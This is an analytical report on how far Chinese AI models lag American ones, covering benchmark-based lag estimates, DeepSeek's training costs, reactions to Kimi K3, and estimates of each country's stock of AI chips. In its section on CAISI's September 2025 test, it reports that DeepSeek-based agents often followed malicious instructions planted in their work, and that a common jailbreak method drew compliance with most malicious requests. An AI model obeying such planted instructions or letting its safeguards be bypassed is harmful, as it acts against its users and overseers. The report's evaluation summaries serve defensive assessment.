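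CAISI changed its tests during the spring in which its estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six, so the fall may not reflect rapid catching up. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, and added a second cyber test. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within three points of each other on the software, science and mathematics benchmarks they shared, and the error margins could explain those differences. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking challenges, scoring 39 percent against an estimated 32 percent for V4 Pro.

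Some of the improvement is probably real, since ECI also puts GLM-5.2 a little over seven months behind the frontier, compared with nine for V4 Pro. But CAISI's two figures still can't be treated as a trend.

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber ability within a week of Moonshot announcing the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. In CAISI's July report, GPT-5.5 had scored 41 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 57 percent.

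The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on about 20.

In the other test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so even a complete success is weak evidence that a model could breach a well-protected company.

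The two institutes did not convert these results into months. They warn that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone and so has a wider error bar than other models' scores. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.5, which was then almost three months old, so the scores show only that the lag was at least that long.

The British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models in general lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. American cyber ability has grown so fast that a lag of this length can mean a score of 0 against 20.

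### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI has the longest series of lag estimates. From 2023 to around the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and counts the time since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag therefore grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model is released. Kimi K3 was 4.9 months behind at its release. By 1 September the lag had grown to 6.4 months, because neither Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) nor DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro (155.2) had beaten it. So an average over all days is longer than the lag people calculate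 on the day of an impressive release.

The measured lag also depends on the definition of "no better". In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. This is close to a comparison of China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times, each time on a random resample of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

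This generous rule gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher gave an average of six months. The average capability gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI adds that the true lag may be longer, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American companies don't release all their best models.

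### One model, from six weeks to eleven months

Kimi K3 led some observers to conclude that the lag had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says its release "reset the AI race overnight". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the model had overturned the conventional view that the lag was six to eight months.

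scaling01's calculations show where such different conclusions come from:

| Scale and method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, interpolation | 1.5 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI (preliminary score), interpolation | 5.3 |
| ECI (preliminary score), trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward-looking, Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
| ECI, forward-looking, Chinese trend | 11 |

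The first four figures are backward-looking. The last two are projections of the time from Mythos Preview's release in April until a Chinese model matches it. The 11-month projection has a 90 percent range of about 9 to 14 months.

The two scales give different lags because they rank the models differently. The Artificial Analysis index placed Kimi K3 between Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier. ECI places Kimi K3 below GPT-5.5, from April, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March. The lag also depends on which American models are included. OpenAI's Pro versions use extra computing power on each answer, and leaving them out would shorten Kimi K3's lag on ECI from 4.9 months to under four.

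ECI is the better scale for general capability, while the Artificial Analysis index is more informative about everyday work. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in some kinds of coding. For example, it matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for AI research.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) found Kimi K3 brittle in a way that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to popular benchmarks. If so, scales built mostly from public tests underestimate how many months Kimi K3 lags behind US models.

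### Converging, constant or diverging?

Applying interpolation to Epoch AI's September scores for every model that was China's best when it came out gives the following lags:

| Model | Release | ECI | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.9 |
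| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.9 |

A straight line fitted to all ten lags is almost flat, at about six months. If the fit uses only the lags from December 2025 onward, the line falls by more than a third of a month every month, which looks like rapid convergence. If it uses only the lags up to March 2026, it shows China falling further behind. Each recent score is uncertain by roughly two points either way, or about seven weeks of progress at the frontier, so most of this variation could be noise. A roughly constant lag is the best description of the year to July 2026, though a slow trend in either direction is also possible.

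A constant lag in months can still mean a growing gap in capability. Before reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. The frontier now rises by 14 points a year, so the same lag means a gap of about 8 points.

This may be why people read the same evidence differently. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described a widening gap in CAISI's May 2026 chart and contrasted it with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had held fairly steady. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes on CAISI's chart, tomwong001 saw two lines with similar slopes, six to nine months apart.

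scaling01's trend lines also give opposite verdicts on the two scales. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On ECI they would never catch up.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the leader's and follower's scores must eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. Both scores approach the maximum, so the difference between them shrinks to nothing even if the leader's computing power grows exponentially faster than the follower's. On a scale without a maximum, the difference can persist or grow.

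Under the same assumptions, the lag in months can grow even as test scores converge. Suppose two countries start level, ability depends only on effective computing power (which includes gains from better algorithms), and that power grows tenfold a year in one country and fivefold in the other. After three years, the follower has 5^3 = 125 times its starting power. The leader reached that level after 2.1 years, so the lag is about 11 months. After six years it is about 22 months, even if both countries' models by then score 99 percent on every existing test.

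The evidence from autumn 2026 points to a longer lag. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index was 4 points in January, according to 虎嗅网, and had grown to 18 by December. The harder tests account for only part of the increase. Ahmed's late-November figure of up to nine months is also consistent with a longer lag.

Other estimates of the lag vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, put it at three to 12 months in a 2026 report, which Huxiu translated in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro lagged by about five to eight months on ECI when they came out in July and August.

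## How DeepSeek's releases changed the estimates in 2025

In 2024, American estimates of China's lag ranged from a few months to a year and a half. OpenAI told senior US officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). An unnamed American AI executive, quoted in the House China Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), complained that some in the industry claimed a lead of 18 months when the real figure was closer to three. Many people in Washington had not heard of DeepSeek. *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, published by From the New World, says its writer never heard anyone there mention the company in 2024.

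### V3 and R1

DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, released its model V3 in December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many small parts, only a few of which process each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated V3 on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, V3 scored 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 65 percent for the October 2024 version of Sonnet.

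R1 followed in January 2025. It was a reasoning model, like the o1-preview model OpenAI had released the previous September. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers started with V3's base model and had it write 16 answers to each question. A program checked the final answers, and training then made the reasoning behind the better ones more likely. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a 2024 American school mathematics competition. For R1 itself, the researchers added worked examples and further training, partly to make the reasoning readable.

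These are some of R1's scores beside those of the December 2024 version of o1, in percent:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's publications because o1 is difficult to use from mainland China, so the two columns come from different testers. The models' scores were still close, except on factual recall.

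### The 5.6 million dollars

The reported cost of training V3 made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It published the same calculation for R1 later in 2025, when the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
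| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

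The 2.8 million chip-hours reported for training V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates about 2.5 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Llama took eleven times as many hours and also uses about eleven times as many parameters on each token, since all 405 billion are always active. Most of the saving can therefore be attributed to V3's mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of its parameters for each token.

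DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is the price of renting chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek pointed out that it leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $41 million. The R1 figure similarly leaves out the cost of first trying the method on a smaller model, using other chips.

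DeepSeek also had far more hardware than it used for V3. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s. Amodei repeats this estimate in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, warns that it may be wrong, and values the chips at about $1 billion. If the estimate is right and all the chips were equally fast, they could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours used for V3 in 56 hours, which is less than 1 percent of their capacity over a year.

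People who compared V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending were therefore comparing one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Measured against that figure, which is the right kind to use, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times.

### Three ways to read the result

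Investors reacted before most of these details were widely understood. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, and American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value. The losses show how little investors had expected a cheap and capable Chinese model, but they are weaker evidence about the gap between the countries, because a cheap rival from any country would threaten profits. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, because companies had always responded to cheaper training by training better models rather than buying fewer chips.

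Many people in Washington concluded that export controls had failed. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

Amodei, who wanted stricter controls, replied that DeepSeek had not been especially short of chips. Its reported stock was within a factor of two or three of what the main American companies had. Some of its chips had probably arrived before they were banned, others were still legal, and some were probably smuggled. He said the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, rather than a few tens of thousands. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade, he argued, but not a hundred billion.

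This is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek proved the controls useless. The claim that the controls helped China is even weaker. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. American companies can also use any technique that saves computing power, and they have more computing power to use it on. The controls did give Chinese companies a reason to use domestic chips, and by June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan had trained a competitive model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on them.

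Later evidence does not fully support either side. By August 2026 the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China, as supporters of the controls wanted, though heavy American spending also contributed. Yet Chinese models stayed roughly six months behind American ones from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Chinese developers were still following closely despite the controls, which had not visibly helped them catch up either. Nobody can observe how good their models would have been with unlimited chips.

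Others concluded that the lag had been short all along and that Americans had failed to notice. There is good evidence for this view. Officials already had OpenAI's estimate of four to six months, and Epoch AI later calculated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023. R1 arrived four months after o1-preview, at the short end of Epoch AI's range. Beliefs changed most among people who had assumed a lead of 18 months or had never thought about it.

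However, the lag grew from under four months in July 2025 to nearly eight in December. Amodei had predicted that the parity would soon end as companies spent more. He explained that R1 had appeared when training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought large gains, so any company with a strong base model could catch up cheaply. DeepSeek later reported spending $294,000 on this training, which supports his explanation.

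Amodei argued that V3 fit the existing trend of falling costs. In his account, better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of about four a year. V3 came roughly a year after the American models it resembled and was somewhat worse, which accounted for perhaps another factor of two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. If an American model cost $45 million, V3 should have cost about $5.6 million, which is what DeepSeek reported. If the American model cost $25 million, V3 should have cost about $3.1 million, so it cost more than the trend implied.

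The argument depends on numbers that outsiders could not check. Amodei declined to say exactly what Sonnet had cost, and offered the factor of four as a guess. In 2020, Amodei's former team estimated the yearly gain from better algorithms at a factor of 1.68, though the estimate left out other savings and was probably out of date. At that rate, V3 should have cost only 3.4 times less than the American models, and $5.6 million would have been impressively cheap. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum discussion of the essay, wondered whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without human examples.

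Even so, the trend explains what happened next better than a unique Chinese breakthrough would. Amodei expected American companies to achieve similar savings soon, and within months there was evidence that they had.

### CAISI's test in September 2025

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the US government's NIST on 30 September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, the May update to R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

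The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. One of the American models matched V3.1's performance across 13 benchmarks at a cost 35 percent lower on average. This is the cost of using a model, not training it, but DeepSeek's low costs in general had alarmed investors in January, and eight months later it no longer had a clear cost advantage.

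CAISI also found large differences in security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results give companies good reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but they are poor evidence of a lag in capability because they depend largely on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards.

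The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". The scores support a clear American lead over DeepSeek, but not a judgement on China as a whole, because CAISI tested only one Chinese developer. On Epoch AI's scale, the best Chinese model that summer was Alibaba's.

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, even though the models were behind US models.

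### Kimi K3, the second "DeepSeek moment"

Much of this happened again in July 2026. SemiAnalysis had just written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Days later, Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, announced Kimi K3. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, said it might be the biggest release of the year. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one in 2025 (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*).

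Markets reacted less than they had to DeepSeek. Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Nvidia fell by 1.2 percent and the Nasdaq 100 index by 1 percent. The chipmaker TSMC lost 7 percent, but investors had already been selling chip shares. Z.ai, a Chinese company that competes directly with Moonshot, fell the most, losing almost 30 percent. Investors may have learned from 2025 that cheap models don't reduce the demand for chips. Liu (2026) reported in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that analysts again expected that demand to keep rising.

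Ryan Fedasiuk, who wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", thought China's lag had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3's rank on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind two American models that were only weeks old, seemed to support this.

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models in the United States, estimated China's lag at three to five months, down from six to nine. Lambert attributed DeepSeek's R1 to the extremely quick adoption of a new method, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 reflected good work on every part of a large model, from data to architecture. Moonshot reported that its improvements made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, at turning computing power into ability. Lambert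 thought people should now consider it more likely that China will take the lead outright, but noted that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model lagged by six months, and considered four the minimum. thezvi warned against judging it only by its strengths, and added that each month of lag now covered more progress than before. Moonshot, the model's developer, conceded that it still slightly trailed the best American models, according to Open Magazine's *China Closes the Gap*.

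An opinion piece summarised in OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that the model was good but not at the frontier, and that it probably lacked dangerous cyber abilities. The British and American cyber tests soon afterwards largely supported this view, but Kimi K3 did complete one attack on a simulated company network, which makes it harder to claim that the model poses no danger.

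Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" has held up worst of the three, and fits only the Artificial Analysis index of the time. Epoch AI's data give a lag of 4.9 months at release, which is within Lambert's range and not far from thezvi's guess. Fedasiuk was nonetheless right that Kimi K3 was much better than many Americans had expected. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) concluded more cautiously that the gap was much smaller than people had thought, and too small for distillation alone to explain.

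### What one release can prove

A single release can disprove a claim that China is far behind. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the first American reasoning model came out, so nobody could reasonably maintain that China was 18 months behind in reasoning. Kimi K3 later ruled out a one-year lag as well, but it did not quite refute SemiAnalysis's claim, because it fell short of the best American model.

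One release is much weaker evidence that the gap is closing. Kimi K3's lag was within the range of the previous year's record-setting Chinese models, so the model was good but not extraordinary. News coverage also favours surprises. Any of China's dozens of developers may release a surprising model, and a model makes headlines when its lag is shortest.

A release also doesn't show how many people a country's AI can serve. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

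## Stocks of AI computing power

A country's exposure to shortages like Moonshot's depends on its stock of AI chips. Nobody publishes a full inventory for either country, so researchers estimate the totals from sales figures, customs records, court cases and satellite photographs.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Chips vary too much in speed for a plain count to be useful. Researchers therefore express each type in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. A country's stock is

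*S* = Σ (*N*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ) × *P*ᵢ / *P*(H100),

where *N*ᵢ is the number of chips of type *i* that the country has acquired, *R*ᵢ is the number it has retired, and *P*ᵢ is the performance of one chip. The usual measure of performance is peak speed, the number of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic) that a chip can carry out in a second.

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits of October 2023, performs 296 trillion, so it counts as 296 / 1,979 = 0.15 of an H100. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as 1. The Ascend 910C was the best AI chip of 2025 from Huawei, China's leading designer. Its 8-bit speed is not public, so Epoch AI doubles its 16-bit speed, which gives 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, or about 0.78 of an H100.

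Peak speed matters most in training. A chip that runs a finished model has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over, and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, often sets the pace. The chips compare quite differently on that measure:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents by speed | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
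|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 3.35 | 1 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.43 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,550 | 0.78 | 3.2 | 0.96 |

China's total depends heavily on whether chips are compared by speed or by memory bandwidth. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China has acquired about 1.5 million H20s and 650,000 910Cs. Together they equal 730,000 H100s by speed and 2.4 million by bandwidth. The American total would change much less, because Nvidia's newer B200 equals about 2.5 H100s by speed and 2.4 by bandwidth.

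Accounting for real utilisation, however, lowers China's total. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and how much depends heavily on software. If engineers get 40 percent of peak speed out of an H100 and 25 percent out of a 910C, the 910C is equivalent to 0.78 × 25/40 = 0.49 of an H100. China's 650,000 chips would then equal about 317,000 H100s, down from about 507,000.

Those percentages are only illustrative, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. But Chinese developers behave as if the difference is large. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, published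 in May 2026, Hugging Face examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site and found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, that had trained on Huawei's chips. Others may have done the same, since many developers don't disclose their hardware.

Retired chips hardly affect the total stock of computing power. An AI chip probably lasts three to six years, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips more than four years old account for 1/2.5⁴, or under 3 percent, of all the computing power ever sold.

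### Sales and licensed exports

Nvidia publishes its revenue but rarely says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting the revenue among chip types, based on the company's comments to investors, and dividing by estimated prices. It estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and 2.5 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive gave figures of 4 million and 3 million. Errors of that size are small compared with the US–China gap of seven or eight to one.

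Legal sales to China are also fairly well documented. ChinaTalk puts them at 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. About half of that is H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025.

The H200 could change this quickly. The United States has begun to license its sale to China, on condition that this doesn't reduce the supply for American customers. If China received three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more AI compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200, a Hopper chip, is old but still useful. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful documented clusters relied mainly on Hopper chips, according to the Institute for Progress.

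A US export licence does not guarantee that chips will reach China. When the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because nobody had confirmed them.

### Chinese production

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI accepts the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail, and suspects that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Many of Huawei's 910C chips contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea.

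Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on the supply of parts. One constraint is manufacturing yield, the share of chips made without a fatal defect. If defects fall at random with density *d*, a piece of silicon of area *A* has none with probability e^(−*Ad*). At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of the 910C's pieces (6.65 square centimetres each) would work. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses smaller pieces of about 4 square centimetres, so 45 percent would work, but each chip contains less silicon.

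High-bandwidth memory is a tighter constraint. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips, and the stacks sit beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year, of which half will use slower, ordinary memory, only 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

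Those 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100-equivalents for the year. The Institute for Progress estimates an even lower figure, cited by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI compute as the United States.

The gap is again smaller when measured by bandwidth than by speed. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be nearly 200 times Huawei's by speed and 71 times by bandwidth.

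### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first calculation starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales them up for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, a range that can change the answer eightfold. The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, although both depend on journalists having found a representative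 part of the trade.

Customs records provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to university buyers.

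In SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the ratio of compute to power in OpenAI's fleet, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's median, though it covers most of an additional year. They note that Chinese customs data show far more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending, but this proves little by itself because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

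### Satellite images and power capacity

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei has been adding buildings since 2023. Analysts dated the opening of one building from a local government notice of completion, and the others from satellite images showing moving cooling-tower fans and parked cars. They estimated the site's electrical power from its cooling equipment, and its computing power from the types of chip available and the share of racks reported to be in use.

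By August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Some American companies publish their power capacity, which makes their computing power easier to estimate. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This is about 920 per megawatt, compared with 480 at Horinger. Applying OpenAI's ratio to a Chinese site full of Huawei chips would therefore overestimate its compute almost twofold.

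### The national totals

According to the newest figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

The most detailed Chinese total is ChinaTalk's, from the spring of 2026:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
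|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Excluding the rented chips, about 1.8 million were in China. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a similar number, around 2 million at the end of 2025. The world total was then about 20 million, so a 72 percent share would give the United States about 14 million. OpenAI used about as much AI compute as there was in all of China.

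The two totals for China agree partly because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. In a companion article, ChinaTalk made a better check by estimating how much compute China's AI developers and users need, without looking at the first result. This estimate was also 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Official Chinese figures are harder to use. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 exaflops (billions of billions of 16-bit operations per second) in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. A government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of that year, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. But the research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 exaflops for that date, so the official definition may have changed between the two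 announcements.

Epoch AI's dataset of large clusters included 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China in March 2025, according to the web page *US vs China*. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only systems that Epoch AI could verify.

All these stocks have grown since. World capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026. If it keeps growing at that pace and each country's share stays the same, the United States will end the year with about 37 million H100-equivalents and China with about 5 million. The figure for China is probably too high unless imports and smuggling have grown enormously, because Huawei is expected to produce only 0.9 million.

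### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

ByteDance rents a large cluster from the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The cluster's chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Epoch AI's figures of 72 and 10 percent are shares by location.

By ownership, the American lead is slightly larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the holdings of the main American cloud companies at 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Use is what matters for building and running models, and here the lead shrinks. In the following comparison, American companies own all the chips that Chinese firms rent:

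| Way of counting, around the end of 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 14.4 million | 1.8 million | 8 |
| Ownership | 16 million | 1.8 million | 9 |
| Use | 15 million | 2.8 million | 5 |

The last row is the least certain, because cloud companies don't say how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound gives a US-to-China ratio of six to one. The upper bound, which would put China ahead, is implausibly high. Five leading American developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so renting 9 million to China would leave the American clouds with very little for their other customers.

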